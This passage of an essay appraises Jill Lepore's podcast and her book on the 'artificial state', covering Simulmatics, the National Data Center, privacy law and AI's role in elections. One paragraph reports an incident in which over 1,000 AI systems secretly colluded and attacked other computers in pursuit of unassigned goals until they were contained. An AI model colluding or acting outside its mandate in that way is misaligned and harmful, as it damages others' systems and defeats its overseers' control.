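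Their historical case is the Simulmatics Corporation. According to Publishers Weekly's *If Then*, Edward Greenfield, an advertising executive, and Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, founded it in 1959. The name joins "simulation" to "automation". Greenfield called the product a "People Machine". In *History Does Not Compute*, a review of Lepore's book on the company, the historian Michael Kramer writes that Greenfield got the idea from watching UNIVAC in 1952 and hoped to help the Democrats start winning again. Greenfield mostly saw the computer get things wrong on television that night, so Draper's apology may have impressed him more than the forecasts did.

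Simulmatics built its simulation from old opinion polls. Pool and the psychologist Robert Abelson described the method in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1961. They took more than 100,000 interviews from polls going back to 1952 and sorted the respondents into 480 types by region, size of town, income, race, religion, sex and party. One type was lower-income white Catholic Democratic women in big eastern cities. For each type they recorded opinions on 52 issues. Eugene Burdick's novel *The 480*, which attacks the company, is named after the number of types.

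To simulate a state, Pool and Abelson estimated how many voters of each type lived there and added up how those types would probably vote. They could then change an assumption and run the simulation again. To simulate a campaign dominated by John F. Kennedy's Catholicism, they moved some Protestant Democrats to Richard Nixon and some Catholic Republicans to Kennedy. The computer worked with averages for each type, which are little help in predicting what one Catholic woman in Boston will do.

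In August 1960 the company advised Kennedy's campaign that he should talk openly about his religion. It argued that he had already lost most of the voters who would leave him over it, and could gain others who disliked prejudice. Kennedy spoke about his religion to Protestant ministers in Houston that September. The timing doesn't show that the report persuaded him, since a politician could think of this without a computer. Kramer writes only that the company became famous by "seeming to help" Kennedy win.

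Pool and Abelson had better evidence for the simulation than for the advice. They reported a correlation of about 0.82 between their simulated results and the real ones across states outside the South, which is good for a model whose newest polls were two years old. It means they had a fair idea of where Kennedy would do relatively well, but it doesn't show that their advice helped him.

After 1960 the company mostly failed. Library Journal's review of *If Then* calls its work on the *New York Times*'s coverage of the 1962 elections "disorganized shambles" and adds that Lyndon Johnson turned the company down for his 1964 campaign. The company later did research for the Defense Department in Vietnam and studied riots in American cities, and was gone by the early 1970s.

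### Reviewers on *If Then*

Lepore's book about Simulmatics, *If Then*, came out in 2020, a few months after the podcast's first season. In her own summary of the book, *IF THEN*, Lepore says the company manipulated consumers and destabilised politics decades before Facebook, and she calls its scientists the "long-dead grandfathers" of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. The New York Journal of Books review, also titled *If Then*, quotes her claim that Simulmatics "helped invent the data-mad and near-totalitarian twenty-first century" and praises the book's research and writing.

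Others doubted that such an unsuccessful company could have done so much. One critic excerpted in Book Marks' *If Then* called the book "fascinating but flawed" because Simulmatics "failed at almost everything it tried to do", but still thought Lepore's conclusions about the present were true. In a reader's review, *Darius Kazemi reviewed If Then by Jill Lepore*, Kazemi says that the company never owned a computer and rented time on university machines, and that its staff put an expensive IBM mainframe in the *Times* offices without knowing how to use it. He had researched the period himself and had never heard of the company. He thinks the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, would have suited Lepore's argument better.

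Simulmatics was not quite as forgotten as Lepore suggests. In a *Technology and Culture* review titled *If Then*, Mari (2021) notes that Charlton McIlwain and other scholars had also explored the company's history.

Kramer offers the best defence. He reads the book as a history of ideas, in which Simulmatics matters for what its founders believed they could do. A failed company can be good evidence that an ambition is old, but it is poor evidence that the company passed the ambition on, as the word "grandfathers" implies. Kramer does link Simulmatics to Silicon Valley through Stewart Brand, a writer who was influential there and admired Pool's later books on communications technology. But that shows Pool's influence rather than the company's, since he might have written those books even if Simulmatics had never existed.

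According to Kramer, Lepore accepts prediction in medicine, astronomy and public health, but not in "the study of the human condition", because she thinks human nature has no laws like gravity. This distinction is hard to maintain, since public health officials have to predict whether people will turn up for a vaccine, and early returns in 1952 were enough to show that Eisenhower was winning. Her objection is stronger against claims to know individuals, or against companies that sell predictions nobody else can check.

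### Did data replace the fact?

Simulmatics is supposed to complete the sequence from mystery to fact to number to data. Chinoy's history of election nights gives a good reason to doubt that one form of knowledge simply followed another. Nineteenth-century newspapers forecast results by comparing early returns with past elections, and Mickelson used this method in Minnesota in the 1940s. UNIVAC did the same calculations much faster, and Chinoy concludes that its method was no "sharp break" with earlier ones.

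Alongside UNIVAC, CBS viewers still heard vote counts, a pollster's analysis, newspapers' calls for their own states, boasts from party officials and reporters' interpretations of it all. For most of the night, UNIVAC was the least useful of these sources.

The stages also overlap much earlier. The 1890 census produced the prison figures that white writers used against Black Americans, and in Lepore's scheme these figures belong to the numbers stage. But clerks had punched the census answers onto cards, and electric machines counted them. The cards were machine-readable records forty years before the 1930s, the earliest date she gives for turning facts into data.

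Lepore can answer much of this if her sequence is about which kind of knowledge has the most prestige, as some of her own remarks suggest. Chinoy's evidence even supports that reading, since he argues that CBS valued the computer largely as a wonder that would raise the network's standing, whatever it added to the analysis.

But data did not gain prestige all at once. On election night in 1952, Sevareid said he was delighted that "our machine competitor" had been wrong for a while. In 1961 a trade magazine listed more than 500 uses for computers, but a 1964 journalism textbook still gave them little role in reporting beyond elections. Engineers and census officials trusted data long before newspaper reporters did, so any single date for the fall of the fact would be wrong for most of these groups.

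## The National Data Center, automation and artificial intelligence

By the mid-1960s, many federal statisticians and economists trusted data enough to want all the government's data in one place. Episode 7, "The Computermen", is about their plan for a National Data Center, which would have stored computer records from every federal agency. The episode compares the center to the Library of Congress, which holds books, and the National Archives, which holds manuscripts.

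An economist studying poverty in 1965 might need figures from several agencies, each of which kept records differently. Supporters of the National Data Center wanted to spare researchers that trouble and help the government see whether its programmes worked. Amelia Acker points out in *How "Archive" Became a Verb* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) that they rarely discussed who would be allowed to use the data. The agencies had promised confidentiality when they collected the information, and the supporters assumed those promises would be kept.

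Many in Congress were wary of the proposed National Data Center, and in 1966 Representative Cornelius Gallagher and Senator Edward Long led hearings on it. The early questions were about what computers could do, but concern soon shifted to how much the government already knew. A Senate subcommittee estimated that the government held about three billion records. Citizens wrote to Gallagher, and actors read their letters in the episode.

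The critics feared the combining of records. A clerk can't learn much about a man from his school report or tax return alone, but adding his army file and police record to them creates a dossier. According to Acker, punch cards had until then protected people's privacy because matching one set of records with another took so long. Magnetic tape removed that protection. Someone would now have to watch over the records, which was hard to do while they were scattered. Studies at the time found that most agencies did not fully know what data they had or where it was.

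This is the best argument for the centre, but it came too late. Fears about privacy and conspiracy, and doubts about the government's competence, defeated the plan. The producers at The Last Archive call its defeat a "missed opportunity" for the government to settle how people's records could be used while the internet was still being planned. They argue that companies made the rules instead, and the episode uses recordings of Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony about Facebook.

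### Would the centre have produced better rules?

Acker largely supports Lepore. She calls the fears of 1966 "perhaps overwrought" and the talk of an Orwellian state by 1970 "highly implausible", but she thinks the critics understood the danger better than the social scientists did. In her view, the plan's failure left room for companies to build their own data banks. The legal scholar Arthur Miller, who had opposed the centre, already called the victory "largely a Pyrrhic one" in 1971.

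Congress made rules about personal records well before most people had heard of the internet, so the producers' phrase "the absence of government action" is too strong. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 let people find out what credit bureaus held on them and dispute mistakes, and it limited who could buy the reports. The Privacy Act of 1974 made federal agencies disclose what systems of records they kept, let people see and correct their own files, and barred agencies from sharing a file without the person's consent unless an exception applied. The exceptions are broad, though, and the Senate's proposal for a privacy commission with real powers shrank to a commission that wrote a study.

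The 1974 act also makes Lepore's counterfactual harder to believe. It contains roughly the rules that a National Data Center would have needed, but Congress applied them to the government and not to most companies. It's hard to see why a Congress that had approved the centre in 1966 would have regulated companies more strictly. Credit bureaus, insurers and advertising agencies already had files on millions of people, and Acker notes that they received very little attention in the hearings. They would have kept those files even if the centre had been built. The missed opportunity was probably a law on what companies could collect, which Congress could have passed with or without the centre.

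The government has since resumed combining its records, as Gallagher's correspondents feared, and no longer needs a central building to do so. An executive order of 20 March 2025, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, directed agencies to give designated federal officials access to all their unclassified records and to share data with one another. That June, the Supreme Court allowed staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, to access Social Security records while a privacy lawsuit continued.

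It is unclear whether this supports Lepore's argument. A centre with its own law and staff might have resisted such an order, or it might have quickly handed over sixty years of linked records.

### Raymond Scott's songwriting machine

The people in "The Computermen" fear what machines will do to them. "Player Piano", the 2023 episode that Naddaff-Hafrey wrote and hosted, is about Raymond Scott, a bandleader who wanted a machine to do his job. Scott's 1937 tune "Powerhouse" is familiar from Warner Bros. cartoons. From about 1959 he worked on the Electronium, a machine for composing music.

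The Electronium had no piano keyboard. The operator set switches and dials, and the circuits produced a musical phrase, partly by chance. He could then try again for a different phrase, or have the machine repeat that one in a higher key, speed it up, or add a second line against it. Berry Gordy, the founder of Motown Records, ordered an Electronium and then hired Scott, who kept rebuilding the machine for years and never really finished it.

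According to its listing, the episode explains what Scott's quest means for "our own AI-addled, ChatGPT world". With both the Electronium and ChatGPT, the machine makes suggestions and a person picks among them. But Scott built his own musical habits into the Electronium's circuits, so it could replace only his own work as a composer. ChatGPT's developers trained it on an enormous amount of other people's writing. Many of today's complaints about AI music are about companies using songs without permission, which Scott didn't do with the Electronium.

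Two later items in the podcast's feed also deal with AI. The 2024 special on *Brown v. Board of Education* features an AI re-creation of the Supreme Court arguments, which the court did not record. This raises the same problem as the re-enactment of Frye's trial, in which an actor read Judge McCoy's lines with a sneer. A transcript doesn't preserve tone, so somebody has to invent it, and a listener is more likely to trust an invention in what sounds like the real lawyer's voice. The 2025 crossover is the episode on robot-rebellion stories from Lepore's series on Elon Musk. According to Pushkin Industries' summary, Lepore argues that such stories are never only about robots. Musk has called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" while working to build it.

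### From the podcast to the artificial state

Lepore developed that thought into a theory of government. She published the essay *The Artificial State* in *The New Yorker* in November 2024, lectured on the subject at Yale, and released the book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* in August 2026. The first half of the book is a history of automated government, some of which she had covered in her work on Simulmatics, and the second half is about science fiction.

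The book repeats the podcast's sequence of mystery, fact, number and data, and adds forms of government to it. Szalai (2026), in *Rule by automation*, a *New York Times* review, explains that monarchies and theocracies rest on mystery, republics on facts, and the artificial state on data and prediction. Lepore calls this account "very schematic". The last stage resembles the first, because "in the age of data, not gods but machines know what humans cannot". Lepore's scheme assigns no government to numbers, though Cummins, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State by Jill Lepore*, describes a state that turns people into numbers and numbers into data.

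The comparison with gods is clever but ignores whether a prediction can be checked. Anyone could compare UNIVAC's forecast with the votes a day later, while nobody in a medieval court could check whether God had made the corpse bleed. A prediction is like a mystery only if its owner keeps it secret or nobody ever finds out what happened, which is true of some but not all commercial algorithms.

Lepore has defined the artificial state in more than one way. In NSPR's *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026), she calls it "government by machine instead of government by consent". In Aventine's *The Uncertainty Boom* (2026), it is a privatised state in which companies take over the work of democratic government without anyone's consent. These complaints differ because a government can use machines without privatising its work, as when its computer calculates veterans' pensions, which Lepore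 does not object to. It can also privatise its work without using machines, as with a private prison run by human guards. Her argument is strongest where both complaints apply.

She thinks they both apply to public debate, which now takes place largely on platforms that a few companies own. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)* (Hedges, 2026), she calls this the most fully established part of the artificial state. Her weaker examples are Facebook's "supreme court" for disputed posts and the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model, Claude. A company doesn't gain power over citizens by calling a document a constitution, and Lepore admits that these examples are partly symbolic. She also told Aventine that bots outnumber humans on every social media platform, but she gave no figures, and the answer would depend on whether one counted accounts,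 posts or what people read.

### Who gave the machines power?

In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction* and her other interviews, Lepore says that nobody set out to replace the nation-state at first. The government bought tabulating machines to count the census, and George Gallup's pollsters knocked on doors until enough people had telephones. In her account, each step was sensible, but in this century a few men who ran very large companies came to see themselves as above the nation-state and began to replace it on purpose.

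The first half of this account is persuasive, and it corrects the podcast, whose question "Who killed truth?" always implied a culprit. The second half depends on what the men intended. Lepore quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". That is good evidence about Thiel, but other evidence needs more care. In 2014 Justine Tunney, a Google engineer, petitioned for the tech industry to take over the government, with Google's Eric Schmidt as chief executive. A Chinese review of the book, Yu Bingxia (2026), in *人造国家* ("Artificial State"), attributes the proposal to Schmidt himself. The petition shows that the idea was around in Silicon Valley, but not that Schmidt wanted the job.

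Yu reduces Lepore's argument to a few people's old wish to control everyone else and finds nothing essentially new in it, but still calls the book the most important philosophical work of 2026. The historian Steven Mintz thinks Lepore has no thesis in the usual sense. *History Without a Master Key* (Mintz, 2026) describes her work as a set of recurring questions about who controls knowledge and who gets to decide. That is a fair description of the podcast, and may explain why its four stages hold up better as questions to ask about a case than as a timetable.

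The trade reviews were warmer. BookBrowse's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State by Jill Lepore* quotes Publishers Weekly's phrase "fiery cri de coeur". The phrase is praise, but it also suggests that the book was written to rouse people rather than to weigh the evidence.

### Can AI manipulate voters?

Lepore grants that recent technology, including AI, has done some good, but she writes that its effects on political debate and representative government "have been almost wholly malign", a line from her book quoted in Shelf Awareness' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). She describes politics as reduced to "the digital manipulation of attention-mining algorithms". In Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*, she calls 2026 "the first AI election", with voters asking chatbots how to vote and campaigns using AI to write tailored messages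 and make deepfakes.

None of this shows that anyone changed a vote. A voter may ask a chatbot about a choice she has already made, and a campaign may send a tailored message to someone who deletes it. As with Rosser Reeves's 1952 television spots, finding out whether the messages changed votes would require comparing people who got them with similar people who didn't.

Lepore told Harvard FAS that using the best available tools in a campaign is "not a terrible idea", but she worries about a slide from talking with constituents to extracting data about them. That would be a loss even if the advertising persuaded nobody, since a politician who never meets voters can't hear the objections that the data left out.

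Voters who ask a chatbot how to vote are a more serious case, because they started the conversation and may well listen to the answer. If one company's chatbot argued for the same candidate in millions of these conversations, it could matter a great deal, even if everyone knew it was doing so. Lepore offers no evidence in these interviews that this has happened.

Lepore bases her claims about the wider damage on research into the decline of democracies since social media arrived. On NSPR she spoke of "abundant evidence across the world" that these technologies have undermined democracy and helped authoritarians. She added that the decline has been much worse in healthy democracies, because the others had less to unravel. But a country with little democracy can't lose much of it, whatever the cause, so the same pattern would appear even if social media had done nothing.

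Lepore's 2024 essay also links the growing influence of algorithms on civic life to a collapse of trust in government. Most of that collapse happened long before social media. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government fell from three-quarters in 1958 to about a quarter by 1980, after Vietnam and Watergate. Algorithms can't have caused that decline, though they may have helped to keep trust low since.

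Lepore's remedy is for people to meet face to face and deliberate. She told Harvard FAS that something in a person's commitment to democracy dies the day they tweet about politics without going to the polling station, talking to the neighbours running it and buying Girl Scout cookies. Szalai finds this side of Lepore sentimental, and points out that a badly paid worker rushing to vote before the polls close is probably not thinking about the beauty of the raised hand.

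### AI's abilities and its owners

A reader might expect Lepore to dismiss AI as hype, but in these interviews she mostly doesn't. She compares the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that astonished the world in 1957, and says that it "did feel huge". When Aventine's interviewer brought up mathematicians whose problems AI was solving, she did not dispute the results. She answered that losing one's proof to a machine was nothing beside "a 60 percent chance of dying in childbirth". (The real risk was never remotely that high. In the United States around 1900, fewer than one birth in a hundred killed the mother.)

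Lepore can accept all this. If anything, it strengthens her argument about ownership, because a machine that can solve problems mathematicians have spent decades on gives more power to whoever owns it.

AI's abilities are harder to reconcile with her suggestion that it offers people little they want. She contrasts it with the railway, whose advantages even Thoreau could see from Walden Pond, and quotes young people who would rather have record shops back. In the same interview she says that most people have "jumped in with both feet", which distresses her. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Some of them may wish AI had never been invented, but they are evidently getting something from it.

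Lepore worries more about the owners of the machines than about the machines themselves. She borrows an argument from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang about a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagines a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which kills everyone because people are in the way and their bodies contain useful minerals. Chiang argues that the modern corporation already pursues one goal without pity or remorse. On this view, there is no particular reason to expect a robot to behave like that unless the people who run such corporations program it to.

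The Hugging Face cyberattack of July 2026, which Hedges raised with Lepore, complicates this. As he described it, more than 1,000 AI systems secretly colluded and attacked other computers in pursuit of goals nobody had assigned them, until OpenAI's staff contained them. Chiang could correctly reply that a company built and trained the systems and is therefore responsible. But an owner who can't control his machine is a different problem from one who has too much control over it, and a law would need to address both.

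### Data centres and the predicted fall

The "fall" in Lepore's title comes largely from fiction. Her favourite example is E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people live alone in underground cells and a machine provides everything until it breaks down. She told Scientific American that in such stories natural limits always stop the machine in the end. But authors choose their endings, so the stories are evidence of what people have feared, not of what will happen. Lepore writes that "nobody should trust historians to make predictions".

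She also accuses Silicon Valley's leaders of misreading these books and treating their warnings as instructions. Musk says that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* influenced him more than any other book, and Lepore reads it as an attack on the very rich. Szalai wonders whether Musk missed the point or doesn't care, and doubts that closer reading would save anyone.

Lepore has firmer evidence from the fight over data centres, the huge computer facilities that run AI. She cites New York's data-centre moratorium and local officials whom voters removed for approving new sites. In August 2026 she said, "You can kind of hear the screaming of the brakes". On NSPR she put opposition at "upwards of 70%" of Americans, but she conflated people who oppose data centres with people who expect nothing good from AI. People who use chatbots every day may still oppose a data centre near their homes.

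The November midterms partly bore her out. Candidates of both parties campaigned on electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Construction has also continued. That same month the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would double their electricity use by 2030, with AI causing about three-quarters of the increase. The agency does expect limits, but more ordinary ones than Forster's: slow grid connections and a shortage of chips and power equipment.
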